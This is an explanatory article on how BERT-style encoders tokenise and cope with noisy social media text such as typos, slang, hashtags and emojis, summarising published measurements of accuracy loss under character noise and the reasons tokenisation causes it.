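# How BERT and similar language models cope with misspellings, hashtags, emojis and other noise in social media text

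## What counts as noisy text, and how does a model like BERT read it?

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns a text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than writing text as a chatbot does. A small program then uses those numbers to sort the text into classes, label its words or compare it with another text. Researchers call this type of model an encoder. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, has nearly the same design but was trained for longer and splits words differently. Both are small and cheap to run compared with current chatbots, so they suit bulk work such as rating the mood of customer comments or flagging abusive posts.

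BERT learned English from books and Wikipedia, which are written differently from social media posts. "Noise" usually means any departure from standard edited writing, whether accidental or deliberate. Eisenstein (2013) preferred a blunter term, "bad language", for text that "defies our expectations about vocabulary, spelling, and syntax", a definition that attributes part of the problem to those expectations.

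### The kinds of noise

Misspellings are the most obvious kind of noisy text. Some are typing slips, such as "complaing" for "complaining", and others occur because the writer doesn't know the spelling, such as "dieing" for "dying". Both examples come from a collection of English tweets used in *A Taxonomy for In-depth Evaluation of Normalization for User Generated Content*, in which van der Goot, van Noord and van Noord sorted non-standard words into fourteen categories. Their annotators distinguished slips from spelling errors by asking whether the sender would make the same mistake if they wrote the message again. The taxonomy also covers missing apostrophes ("im"), words split in two ("pre order") and words run together ("alot").

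Grammatical errors can leave every word correctly spelled, as when someone writes "a" for "the", "do" for "doing", or two words in the wrong order. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) measured how often people make such errors in order to imitate them. Leaving out capitals and punctuation removes the marks that show where a sentence ends or a name begins. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used rules to produce this example: "the stamina of debra reeves however we do know".

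Abbreviations and slang include "ppl" for "people", "govt" for "government", "l8" for "late", "lol" and "cuz". Stretched words repeat a letter for effect, as in "yesssss". Sanguinetti, Cassidy and colleagues (2020), in *Treebanking User-Generated Content*, collected many such forms across languages. They also noted an error introduced by a phone's autocorrect, which changed the Irish word "coicíse" (fortnight) to "concise", a word that an English spelling checker would not flag.

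Hashtags, mentions of other users and links are features of the platform more than of the language, though a hashtag can be part of a sentence's grammar. *How Noisy Social Media Text, How Diffrnt Social Media Sources?* (Baldwin, Cook and colleagues, 2013) contrasts "love this #awesome view out of my window", where the tag is an ordinary adjective, with "Swinging with the besties! #awesome", where it stands outside the sentence. Most emojis, and the older emoticons typed from punctuation marks, also stand outside the sentence, but Sanguinetti and colleagues found French writers using the heart emoticon in place of the verb in "je t'aime".

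### Accidents and choices

Many of these departures carry meaning. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) showed 217 British participants pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, and asked for ratings from 0 to 100. Tweets in standard spelling averaged 66 for formality and 75 for carefulness, compared with 22 and 33 for the non-standard versions. Participants also judged the writers of the non-standard versions to be about eleven years younger.

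The formality and carefulness ratings did not always move together. Swapping two letters in "I'm available today" lowered its formality from 67 to 45 but its carefulness from 78 to 26. People rated "2day will be better" as very informal but still moderately careful. Readers evidently distinguish typos from deliberate respellings.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a study of how writers signal emotion online, treats capitals, stretched words, repeated punctuation and emojis as the written counterparts of loudness, pitch, facial expression and touch. In the tweets that van der Goot, van Noord and van Noord annotated, most of the non-standard words were intentional, and about half of the intentional respellings followed the sound of the word, as in "rizky" for "risky". Some people also misspell words on purpose to evade automated moderation.

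Readers can't be certain whether a non-standard spelling is deliberate, and Nguyen and Rosseel warn against trying to tell, as do Sanguinetti and colleagues. "Definately" may be ignorance or a joke. The distinction still matters for lexical normalisation, which means rewriting non-standard words in standard form. Changing "certianly" to "certainly" loses nothing, but changing "yesssss" to "yes" removes the enthusiasm, which a sentiment classifier may need. Van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) concede in *MultiLexNorm*, a benchmark for lexical normalisation in twelve languages and language pairs, that normalisation may remove social signals.

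### How common noise is

MultiLexNorm also gives a first estimate of how common noise is. In its English part, which consists of tweets, annotators judged that 6.9% of words needed a standard form. The figure is low partly because they left alone hashtags, usernames, links, punctuation, interjections such as "hahaha", abbreviations of whole phrases such as "lol" and, in English, capitals. Under earlier rules that expanded "lol", the figure for the same tweets was 9.1%. Other English collections in the comparison by van der Goot and colleagues range from 3.3%, for a customer-support forum, to 28.7%, for tweets where annotators also corrected capitals and could insert or delete words.

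Rates differ at least as much between languages. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds five Asian languages and reports rates from 4.7% for Thai tweets to 47.5% for Indonesian Instagram comments.

Another measure of noise comes from collections of corrected writing, in which teachers or annotators mark every error, including errors of grammar and punctuation. The error rate is the share of tokens (words and punctuation marks) that need an edit. Náplava and colleagues found a rate of 4.7% in English essays by native-speaking students and 15.6% in Czech web discussions. Essays by people learning Czech reached 22.1%, so the rates for native writers should not be taken to represent everyone who posts in a second language.

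Baldwin and colleagues used the crudest measure of noise, the share of words missing from a dictionary. About 24% of the words in tweets from 2011 and 2012 were missing, compared with 17% in edited British English. Most of the missing words in edited text are names, so the gap of seven or eight points is a better guide to noise than the full 24%.

| Text | What counts as a departure | Share | Source |
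|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, MultiLexNorm rules | Non-standard words, leaving out "lol", hashtags, capitals and punctuation | 6.9% of words | van der Goot and colleagues |
| The same tweets, earlier rules | Non-standard words, including "lol" | 9.1% of words | van der Goot and colleagues |
| Indonesian Instagram comments | Non-standard words, including capitals | 47.5% of words | Buaphet and colleagues |
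| English essays, native students | Any correction, including grammar and punctuation | 4.7% of tokens | Náplava and colleagues |
| Czech web discussions | Any correction, including grammar and punctuation | 15.6% of tokens | Náplava and colleagues |
| English tweets, 2011–12 | Words missing from a dictionary, including names | about 24% of words | Baldwin and colleagues |

These rates are not interchangeable. For example, a tweet with correct spelling, no capitals and three emojis counts as clean under the MultiLexNorm rules for English.

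*Emoji Use At All-Time High* (2021), an analysis of 6.7 billion tweets by the emoji reference site Emojipedia, found that 20.7% of tweets in July 2021 contained at least one emoji. The National (2023), citing the same site, put the share at about 27% in March 2023, up from 4% in July 2013.

The number of hashtags, emojis and links in a post varies greatly with platform and subject. In the real posts used in *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (2025), tweets about US elections averaged 1.37 hashtags, while Reddit posts in the same collection averaged 0.06. Influencers' Instagram posts averaged 2.65 hashtags and nearly two emojis, and their YouTube descriptions averaged eleven links.

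### From a sentence to an answer

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show how a line from a film review reaches BERT in stages: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature".

Before BERT reads a text, a program cleans it. For the uncased version of BERT, which Kumar and colleagues tested, the program converts capitals to lowercase and strips accents; for a cased version, it keeps both. It then splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks, so "point-to-point" becomes five units. Engineers often add their own steps before this cleaning, such as replacing every username with the same placeholder.

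The tokeniser then cuts the words into tokens, the units the model works with. The twelve words of the review become thirteen tokens because "communicates" is split into two.

Each token's starting vector is a row in a large table, with 768 numbers per row in the smaller standard version of BERT. The program adds a second vector for the token's position in the sentence. At this stage "nature" has the same row whether the sentence is about human nature or a nature reserve.

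Attention layers add context to each token's vector, and the smaller BERT has twelve of them, one after another. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It multiplies a token's query with the key of every token in the sentence, number by number, and adds up the products; a high sum means a strong match. After scaling, it converts the sums into weights that add up to one, then uses them to mix the value vectors and update the token's vector. After twelve layers, the vector for "nature" depends heavily on the words around it.

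Because of this mixing, one damaged word doesn't necessarily ruin a sentence, since the words around it contribute to its vector. But if its vector is misleading, it can also distort the vectors of those words.

The last step produces the task output. BERT places a marker at the start of every text, and for classification, a small classifier uses the marker's final vector to predict a label such as "positive" or "negative". For tagging, such as finding names, a classifier labels each token using that token's final vector. For comparison, the model can take two texts together and return a similarity score.

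### Two ways of cutting words

BERT's tokeniser is called WordPiece. It has a fixed list of about 30,000 entries, some of them whole words and some pieces of words. Two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. For each word, the program looks for the longest entry that matches from the first letter, cuts that off and repeats the search on the remainder. With "communicates" it goes like this:

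1. The program looks up all twelve letters. "Communicates" is not in the list.
2. It drops the last letter and looks up "communicate". That is in the list, so it becomes the first token.
3. The letter "s" remains. The program looks for "##s", finds it and stops.

The split falls between the stem and the ending, and the two vectors together give the model a fair approximation of the word. This is partly luck, because the rule ignores meaning. In another example from Kumar and colleagues, the correctly spelled surname "Bratt" is split into "brat" and "##t".

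WordPiece never changes an earlier cut. If no entry fits the remaining letters, it replaces the whole word with a single token, [UNK]. Ordinary English letters rarely cause this, because the list contains every letter as a piece. A misspelled word is therefore usually kept, but split into more and stranger pieces, which is what "fragmentation" refers to. Many emojis have no entry and become [UNK].

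RoBERTa uses byte-level BPE (byte-pair encoding). Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values. A plain English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two and most emojis take four or more. To build its list of tokens, a program starts with the 256 values, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit and counts again. It might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". RoBERTa's list comes from about 50,000 such merges. The tokeniser then splits a new text into bytes and applies the merges in the order they were learned until no more fit. This turns common words into single tokens and leaves rare ones in several pieces.

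RoBERTa's tokeniser uses byte-level BPE, which can encode any text as bytes, so it does not need [UNK]. It can pass on any emoji or garbled word intact, but the model may not have learned anything useful about it. The tokeniser also keeps capitals and treats the space before a word as part of the token. "Nature", "nature" and "nature" after a space are therefore three different strings, and the model has to learn from examples that they are the same word.

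### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The numbers inside an encoder come from two rounds of training. In the first, pre-training, a program picks about 15% of the tokens in a text, hides most of them, and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. The program adjusts the numbers slightly after each wrong guess. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to billions of words.

BERT was pretrained on about 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia, nearly all of it edited. RoBERTa trained on roughly ten times as much text, adding news and other web pages. These included more everyday writing, but social media posts were still not the main source. Using an encoder trained this way on tweets creates a distribution shift, meaning that the text it processes differs from the text it was trained on. For example, the encoder has a well-trained vector for "tomorrow",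 but it splits "tmrw" into pieces whose vectors it learned mostly from other words.

Predicting hidden words teaches the model to fill gaps from context, which should help with noise. But unlike a hidden word, a misspelling is split into pieces that have their own vectors, and the input doesn't mark them as errors to ignore.

The second round, fine-tuning, uses labelled examples of one task. Náplava and colleagues placed a small network with one hidden layer on top of BERT and trained it to predict the scores or labels of each dataset. Two of these datasets, both much smaller than the pre-training text, recur in work on noise. SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. STS-B has 5,749 pairs of sentences, each with a human similarity rating from 0 to 5.

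Experiments add noise at different stages. Náplava and colleagues first fine-tuned on clean text and added noise to the test examples, which imitates a deployed system receiving messy text from users. Kumar and colleagues added noise to the whole dataset before splitting it, so their model also trained on noisy examples. A drop in performance in the second design is harder to attribute to the model's unfamiliarity with noise.

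### How researchers measure the damage

Accuracy is the share of examples the model gets right. It is misleading when one class is rare. For example, if 2% of posts are abusive, a classifier that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

F1 deals with that by combining precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of items that should have been flagged and were. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so F1 is high only when both are high. Kumar and colleagues report F1 for SST-2, while Náplava and colleagues report accuracy, so their scores can't be compared directly, even on the same sentences.

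Similarity tasks use human ratings instead of right or wrong labels, so researchers compute the correlation between the model's scores and those ratings. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rank order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

To compare losses across tasks with different starting points, it helps to express them as a relative drop:

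relative drop = (score on clean text − score on noisy text) / score on clean text × 100%

When Kumar and colleagues replaced 5% of the characters in SST-2 with those on neighbouring keys, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.80, a relative drop of about 10%. Relative drops can understate the damage on tasks with two equally common classes, where guessing scores 50%. A fall from 90% to 50% is a relative drop of only 44%, but it leaves the model no better than guessing.

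A noise rate is also unclear without its unit. Words in the tweets that Baldwin and colleagues measured average 3.8 letters, so altering 5% of characters at random changes nearly 18% of words. The setting in a noise program can also differ from the share of text it changes. Ryu and colleagues used a setting of 0.3 for every kind of noise and found that removing punctuation and capitals altered 16% of tokens, typos and informal spelling altered between 25% and 29%, and all of them combined altered 47%.

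## How much accuracy do misspellings cost, and why?

Kumar and colleagues published one of the first clear measurements of how much misspellings reduce BERT's accuracy. They were building a system that screens job applicants over WhatsApp, and the applicants' replies were full of typing and spelling errors. To imitate these errors, they replaced characters with those on neighbouring keys, so that "d" could become "e", "s", "x", "c", "f" or "r". The model also trained on noisy examples, so it could adapt to them.

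Scores still fell steeply with 10% of characters replaced. F1 dropped from 0.89 to 0.70 on SST-2 and from 0.93 to 0.62 on IMDB, a set of 50,000 longer film reviews. On STS-B, the correlation with human similarity ratings dropped from 0.89 to 0.65.

A noise rate of 10% sounds mild, but it counts characters, and a single wrong letter misspells a whole word. If p is the share of characters replaced and n is the number of letters in a word, then:

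chance that a word is misspelled = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each character independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, chance of containing at least one error. At a 10% rate, the chance is about 41%. A ten-letter word has a 40% chance at the lower rate and a 65% chance at the higher one, while "of" has only 10% and 19%. Long words usually carry more of a sentence's meaning than short ones, so this noise tends to affect the words that matter most.

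The sentiment figures may overstate the losses. Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to the same version of BERT in a follow-up, also titled *Noisy Text Data*, and found much smaller losses on both sets of film reviews. The table compares the two experiments, using F1 for IMDB and SST-2 and correlation for STS-B.

| Characters replaced | Five-letter words misspelled | IMDB, 2020 | IMDB, 2021 | SST-2, 2020 | SST-2, 2021 | STS-B, 2020 | STS-B, 2021 |
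|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

At 10% noise, the relative drop on IMDB is 33% in the original experiment and 6% in the follow-up. The follow-up doesn't comment on the gap, though different fine-tuning settings could explain it. The follow-up's sentiment scores are easier to believe, because the original experiment reports an F1 of 0.44 for a model trained and tested on equally noisy reviews. Random guessing gives about 0.5 on IMDB, where the two classes are equally common, so the lower score suggests that something went wrong in training. Reviewers also tend to repeat their verdict in a long review, so a few intact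 words should be enough to recover it.

The two experiments' results are much closer on STS-B, with relative drops of 27% and 30% at the same noise level. Rating how similar two short sentences are depends on small differences between them, and the sentences contain little repetition to make up for a misspelled word.

Bagla and colleagues also tested tasks that the original experiment left out. At 10% noise, BERT's F1 for finding names in news text fell from 94.5 to 85.0. On SQuAD 2.0, where the model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph, it fell from 71.8 to 55.2. RoBERTa lost less on both tasks and scored higher than BERT in nearly every test. Bagla and colleagues don't settle why, but RoBERTa's larger and more varied training text or its different way of splitting words may have helped.

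### One typo in an important word

Tests with random typos don't show how much the loss of accuracy depends on which words are misspelled. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) put between one and ten typos into each of 872 sentences from film reviews. They chose which words to misspell by gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if the word's vector changed slightly. A word with a high gradient is one the prediction depends on, such as "inspire" in a sentence about whether a film inspires its audience.

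| Typos per sentence | Accuracy, high-gradient words | Accuracy, low-gradient words | Accuracy, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

(The paper is slightly inconsistent about the most quoted of these figures. Its text and another of its tables imply 70.3% after one high-gradient typo, rather than 69.0%.)

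It would be a mistake to read the last column as the effect of an average typo. The program works like this:

1. It picks a word, by gradient or at random.
2. It generates several possible typos for that word.
3. It runs the classifier on each version of the sentence. If any version changes the answer, the program counts the sentence as a failure and stops.
4. If none does, it keeps the version that raised the model's error most, and moves on to another word until it has used up its allowance of typos.

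Every column therefore shows the worst of several attempts. The random column is clear evidence of this, because its accuracy ends at 39.3%. Truly random changes to the text could lower accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing, but not well below it.

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues tested an older type of classifier, which uses one fixed vector for each whole word, on the typos they had chosen to fool BERT. Its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.0% after one typo and to 75.8% after five, a far smaller loss than BERT's. This test is closer to ordinary conditions because, although the typos were still in important words, the researchers hadn't chosen them to fool this classifier.

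The program used six types of typo: an inserted character, a missing one, two swapped letters, a neighbouring key pressed by mistake, a spelling based on sound, and an entry from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. Neighbouring-key typos did the most harm, partly because they can turn letters into digits, as in "9wn" for "own". Insertions did the least harm. An extra letter at the end of a word often leaves most of its tokens unchanged. For example, "robustness" is split into "robust" and "##ness", and "robustnesss" only adds "##s".

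Typos reduced accuracy even more in question answering than in sentiment analysis. On an earlier version of SQuAD, one typo in a high-gradient word of the question cut the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 23.6%, and one in a low-gradient word cut it to 41.8%. A question is short, and the model uses it to locate the answer in a longer text, so misspelling even one word can make the answer much harder to find.

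The typos that did the most damage to BERT were also the ones that hurried readers were most likely to miss. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos in 100 of the altered film-review sentences. With one typo per sentence, the participants noticed about 16 of the high-gradient cases and 20 of the low-gradient ones. With five, they noticed 19 and 41. Errors in very common words were easier to notice, as in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", where the typo didn't change BERT's prediction.

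### Errors modelled on real writing

Neither method reproduces the mixture of mistakes people make. Náplava and colleagues came closer by turning their counts of real errors in English, Czech, German and Russian into an error profile for each group of writers. They used these profiles to automatically add errors to clean test sentences at any chosen rate, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

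Náplava and colleagues found that scores fell roughly in a straight line as the share of edited tokens rose to 30%, the highest rate they tried. The slope was similar for profiles with different mixtures of errors, such as those of Czech students and people learning Czech. They concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the distribution of error types. This is compatible with the findings of Sun and colleagues, who searched for harmful positions, because a program that scatters errors over thousands of sentences hits important and unimportant words alike, and the differences average out.

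Misspellings reduced accuracy most in lemmatisation, which means finding the dictionary form of a word ("go" for "went"). On Czech text with the errors of second-language learners, the tested system made about 20 times as many lemmatisation errors as on clean text. It made about eight times as many errors in part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. A lemmatiser has to produce every letter of the dictionary form from a word whose letters may be wrong, while a tagger only has to choose a category, which is often clear from the word's ending or the neighbouring words.

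These multiples look large partly because the system made few errors on clean text. The system also combined BERT's vectors with vectors it built from whole words and characters, so the results don't reflect BERT alone.

### Newer encoders

More recent encoders are still vulnerable to character errors. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested nine models that turn a whole sentence into one vector, including the BGE and E5 families, which are built on BERT's design. Search engines use these vectors to find texts with similar meanings. Replacing 10% of characters at random cut the models' STS-B scores to between 51% and 63% of their scores on clean text. Deleting 10% of the words instead left them at between 87% and 89%.

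This comparison makes character noise look worse than it is, because 10% of characters and 10% of words are different amounts of damage. The conversion above helps. Replacing 10% of characters misspells about 41% of five-letter words. For deleted words, Tao and colleagues found that all nine models follow nearly the same curve:

share of clean score kept ≈ e^(−1.5 × share of words deleted)

Deleting 41% of the words would therefore leave about 54% of the score, which is within the range measured for character noise. By this rough calculation, misspelling a word lowers these models' scores about as much as deleting it.

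Search results also got worse when only the query contained errors. On a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, the nine models kept between 56% and 77% of their ranking quality at 10% character noise. The larger versions of BGE and E5 declined only slightly more slowly than the smaller ones.

*Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in Bangla, found a similar weakness outside English. XLM-R large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, lost 11.4 points of F1 on average under noisy conditions, and BanglaBERT Large lost 14.6.

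The best-known recent successor to BERT is ModernBERT, which Answer.AI and LightOn released in December 2024. According to their announcement, *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), it is faster and more accurate than its predecessors and can process about 8,000 tokens at once, compared with 512 for most encoders. There seem to be no published measurements of its performance on misspelled text. It still processes text as pieces of words, so better scores on clean text don't guarantee that it handles typos better.

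### From "nature" to "natuee"

The problem starts in the tokeniser, WordPiece, which splits words that aren't in its vocabulary into pieces. "Nature" is in the vocabulary, so BERT receives it as a single token with its own well-trained vector. Kumar and colleagues give an example of a film review with added noise, in which "nature" became "natuee". WordPiece splits this into "nat", "##ue" and "##e".

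When "nature" is misspelled, BERT no longer receives the vector for that word, and nothing in its input points back to it. A person can see that five of the six letters are correct, but BERT receives three entries from a table instead of letters. The table is organised without regard to spelling, so it does not reflect that "nat" and "nature" begin alike.

The new pieces also carry associations from other words that contained them in BERT's training data. In the same sentence, "rathee" (for "rather") becomes "rat" and "##hee". "Abd" (for "and") is on the list, so WordPiece leaves it whole and BERT treats it as a different word.

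Fragmentation also makes the input longer. The clean sentence has 13 tokens and the noisy one has 17. Every token after an extra piece moves to a new position, which changes the position vector that BERT adds to it. A long review may also run past the 512-token limit and lose its ending. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) measured this growth on SST-2 and on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's input grew by about 30% on SST-2 and 29% on MNLI, and its accuracy fell by a relative 20% and 24%. PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image, lost much less accuracy. The modest growth in length suggests that the 40% refers to words, since replacing 40% of characters would damage nearly every word.

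Tao and colleagues counted how many tokens have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. For WordPiece, changing 10% of characters required edits equal to 72% of the original length. Deleting 10% of words required only 9%, because the tokens of the other words stayed the same. The number of token edits doesn't fully explain how far the sentence's vector moves, however. Among cases with equally many edits, deleting words moved the vector about three times as far as changing characters did, evidently because the fragments of a misspelled word preserve some information about it.

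Kumar and colleagues also have indirect evidence that the misleading pieces WordPiece makes from misspelled words seem to be better than none. They replaced WordPiece with a simpler tokeniser that splits only at spaces, so every misspelled word became [UNK]. On STS-B at 10% noise, the correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.65 for WordPiece. The simpler tokeniser was already worse on clean text, at 0.69 against 0.89, because it also lost correctly spelled words that aren't in BERT's vocabulary. But noise also reduced its score by a larger proportion, 41% against 27%.

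How much of a word's meaning survives a misspelling depends on how the misspelled word splits into tokens. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, took adjectives such as "crazy" and "amazing" from a list of positive and negative words. They made typos by swapping two inner letters or hitting a neighbouring key, and collected stretched spellings from 1.6 million tweets. They sorted each misspelling by which of the word's original tokens it kept, and compared BERT's vectors for the correct and noisy forms. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

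| Original tokens that survive | Example | Share of typos | Share of stretched words | Similarity to correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the word was one token | "tasty" → "taaasty" | 36% | 70% | 0.29 |
| None; the word was several tokens | "stun" → "stunn" | 14% | 2% | 0.41 |
| Some | "effectiveness" → "efectiveness" | 49% | 6% | 0.58 |
| All, with extra pieces added | "hilarious" → "hilariousss" | almost none | 22% | 0.69 |

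For comparison, the average similarity between a correctly spelled adjective and the word "the" was 0.69. By this measure, BERT's vectors for half of all typos were much less similar to the intended word than its vector for "the" was. These scores are hard to interpret, because BERT's vectors all point in broadly similar directions and whole words are being compared with averages of fragments.

In a second test, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether a word is positive or negative, then tested them on misspellings of words they had classified correctly in standard spelling. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Across BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a more compact relative of BERT), accuracy was between 56% and 66% when the misspelling kept none of the original word's tokens, between 75% and 80% when it kept some, and above 90% when it kept all of them.

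BERT also handled misspellings better when a large piece of the word survived, such as "upset" from "upsetting", than when only small fragments did. Extra pieces did more harm inside a word than at the end, with accuracy of 74% when they interrupted the original tokens and 91% when they followed them. Each further piece tended to move the vector further from the original. People often stretch the last letter of a word for emphasis, which should make some of these spellings less harmful, but 70% of the stretched words in the tweets had still lost their single original token.

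Misspellings do the most damage to common words. A common word usually has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary, which one wrong letter makes unusable, while a rare word split into three pieces may keep two of them. *Semantics or spelling?* (Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel, 2024) confirmed this by changing one random character in each of 68,000 words. The vectors lost up to 60% of their similarity to the originals, and the loss was greatest for words with the fewest tokens. Most English words have only one or two. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, also found that those that keep whole words together are more vulnerable to single-character errors than those that use smaller pieces.

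The strongest evidence that the tokeniser contributes to the loss comes from a controlled comparison by Tao and colleagues. They gave four encoders the same further training and then replaced 10% of characters. The three that read pieces of words lost between 45% and 51% of their scores on STS-B. CANINE, which reads single characters, lost 30%, so misspellings reduce accuracy even without fragmentation.

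### Can context repair a misspelled word?

The words around a misspelling often contain enough information to identify it. BERT learned to fill gaps from surrounding words, so it might be able to work out what "natuee" means from "something rather beautiful about human". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) studied words with scrambled letters, which people can read surprisingly well if the first and last letters stay in place. Scrambling makes some words indistinguishable, such as "form" and "from", but this happens to only 1,372 of the roughly 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts.

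They took about 2.5 million sentences containing one of these words, hid the word, and checked which candidate BERT considered most likely. BERT chose the right word 96.6% of the time. When they also scrambled the first and last letters, more words became confusable, but BERT still chose correctly in 97.0% of cases. It had trouble with a few pairs of words that fit similar sentences. For example, when the hidden word was "spectre", BERT chose it over "sceptre" only 39% of the time.

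This was an easy version of the problem, because the rest of the sentence was clean, a marker showed which word was missing, and BERT had to choose from a short list of real words. An actual misspelling has no such marker. Matthews and colleagues gave the models 100 words of correctly spelled context, but this did not significantly reduce the damage to the misspelled word's vector in any of them. The context may contain the information needed to repair the word, but a model trained mostly on clean text doesn't make much use of it.

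The loss of accuracy still depends on the task. A sentiment classifier can ignore a misspelled word's distorted vector if "beautiful" is intact two words away, which is probably why accuracy on long reviews fell so little in the 2021 experiment. A model that has to label the misspelled word itself, or find it in a paragraph, can't ignore that vector.

Heavy noise also damages the context around each word. In the English tweets of MultiLexNorm, 6.9% of words are non-standard. Assuming errors fall independently, both neighbours of a given word are in standard form about 87% of the time. If 41% of words are misspelled, that share falls to 35%.

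Sperduti and Moreo then asked whether an encoder could learn to read scrambled text from the start. They trained small versions of BERT on Wikipedia, one on normal text and one on text with the inner letters of every longer word sorted alphabetically, which turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng". After 500,000 training steps, the normal model averaged 0.712 on eight language tasks and the scrambled one 0.675. With four times as much training, the scrambled model reached 0.709. The normal model didn't get the extra training, so comparing 0.709 with 0.712 slightly favors the scrambled one.

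A third model, trained on words with all their letters sorted, stayed at 0.694 however long it trained. Sorting evidently removed information about which letters came first and last, and more training couldn't replace it.

The near-recovery of the model with sorted inner letters is limited evidence of how BERT handles typos. Sorting always turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng", so the model could learn that string as if it were an ordinary word in a new language, with a tokeniser built for that language. Real typing errors turn one word into dozens of different strings, most of which the model will see rarely or never. The experiment does show that BERT needs each word to be spelled consistently, but not necessarily correctly.

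There is less evidence about where in a model any repair happens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) looks for the internal components that respond to typos, but it studies large generative models, not encoders like BERT. Generative models read text from left to right, so when they process a misspelled word they can't yet use the words after it. BERT can use the words on both sides from its first layer, so it may well divide any repair differently among its components.

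### Artificial and real misspellings

Most of these figures come from errors that a program made. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) call such errors "synthetic" and those found in real texts "natural". They use "hybrid" for misspellings that people made but researchers inserted into other sentences. The boundaries aren't sharp, since a person could make almost any error that a program can. The errors that Náplava and colleagues generated are close to hybrid, because their frequencies come from real writing.

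Synthetic errors are usually much denser than real ones. To compare them, we can reverse the earlier formula and convert a share of words into a share of characters. The words in Baldwin and colleagues' tweets averaged 3.8 letters. At that length, the 6.9% of words that are non-standard in MultiLexNorm's English tweets would correspond to about 1.9% of characters. Many of those words are deliberate spellings such as "ppl", so the rate of accidental errors is lower. By the same calculation, the Czech web discussions, where 15.6% of tokens were corrected, come to only 3% or 4% of characters, and some of those corrections concern grammar or punctuation.

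Experiments with errors in 10% or 20% of characters therefore test text that hardly anyone writes. The lowest rate that Kumar and colleagues tried, 2.5%, is a better guide to ordinary tweets. At that rate, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.86 on SST-2 and from 0.93 to 0.85 on IMDB, and the correlation on STS-B fell from 0.89 to 0.84. The follow-up found smaller losses, so the true loss on sentiment is probably a few per cent at most. The loss is likely to be higher for similarity and search. These estimates don't apply to Indonesian Instagram comments, where almost half the words are in non-standard form.

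Real misspellings also recur. "Definately" is common on the web, and a model trained on web pages may have learned what it means. A random substitution such as "dirsctioje" (for "directions"), an example from Kumar and colleagues, probably occurs nowhere else. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not hold for frequent misspellings, and their follow-up a year later didn't settle the question. Programs that generate typos from a computer keyboard's layout also produce errors like "8ts" for "its", which a phone's autocorrect would usually catch. Character noise also leaves out the wrong words that autocorrect inserts.

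Real errors may also bunch together when a writer is in a hurry or struggles with one long word. Tao and colleagues tested this by altering the same share of characters, either singly or in runs. Scattered single characters caused 0.73 edits to the token sequence per token, while runs of twelve caused 0.36, because the same number of wrong letters fell on fewer words. Programs that scatter errors evenly therefore tend to exaggerate the damage for a given share of altered characters.

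Tests on sentences with their original errors are much rarer, because someone has to correct each sentence by hand to provide a clean version for comparison. Náplava and colleagues did this for 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into an online translation service. A translation system trained on clean text scored 50.9 on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals, measured by overlap with human translations, a relative drop of 15%. This figure doesn't necessarily apply to BERT classifiers, because translation is more demanding than classification and the system was not an encoder like BERT. But it does show that the errors people make, and not only those generated by programs, can make a model perform worse.

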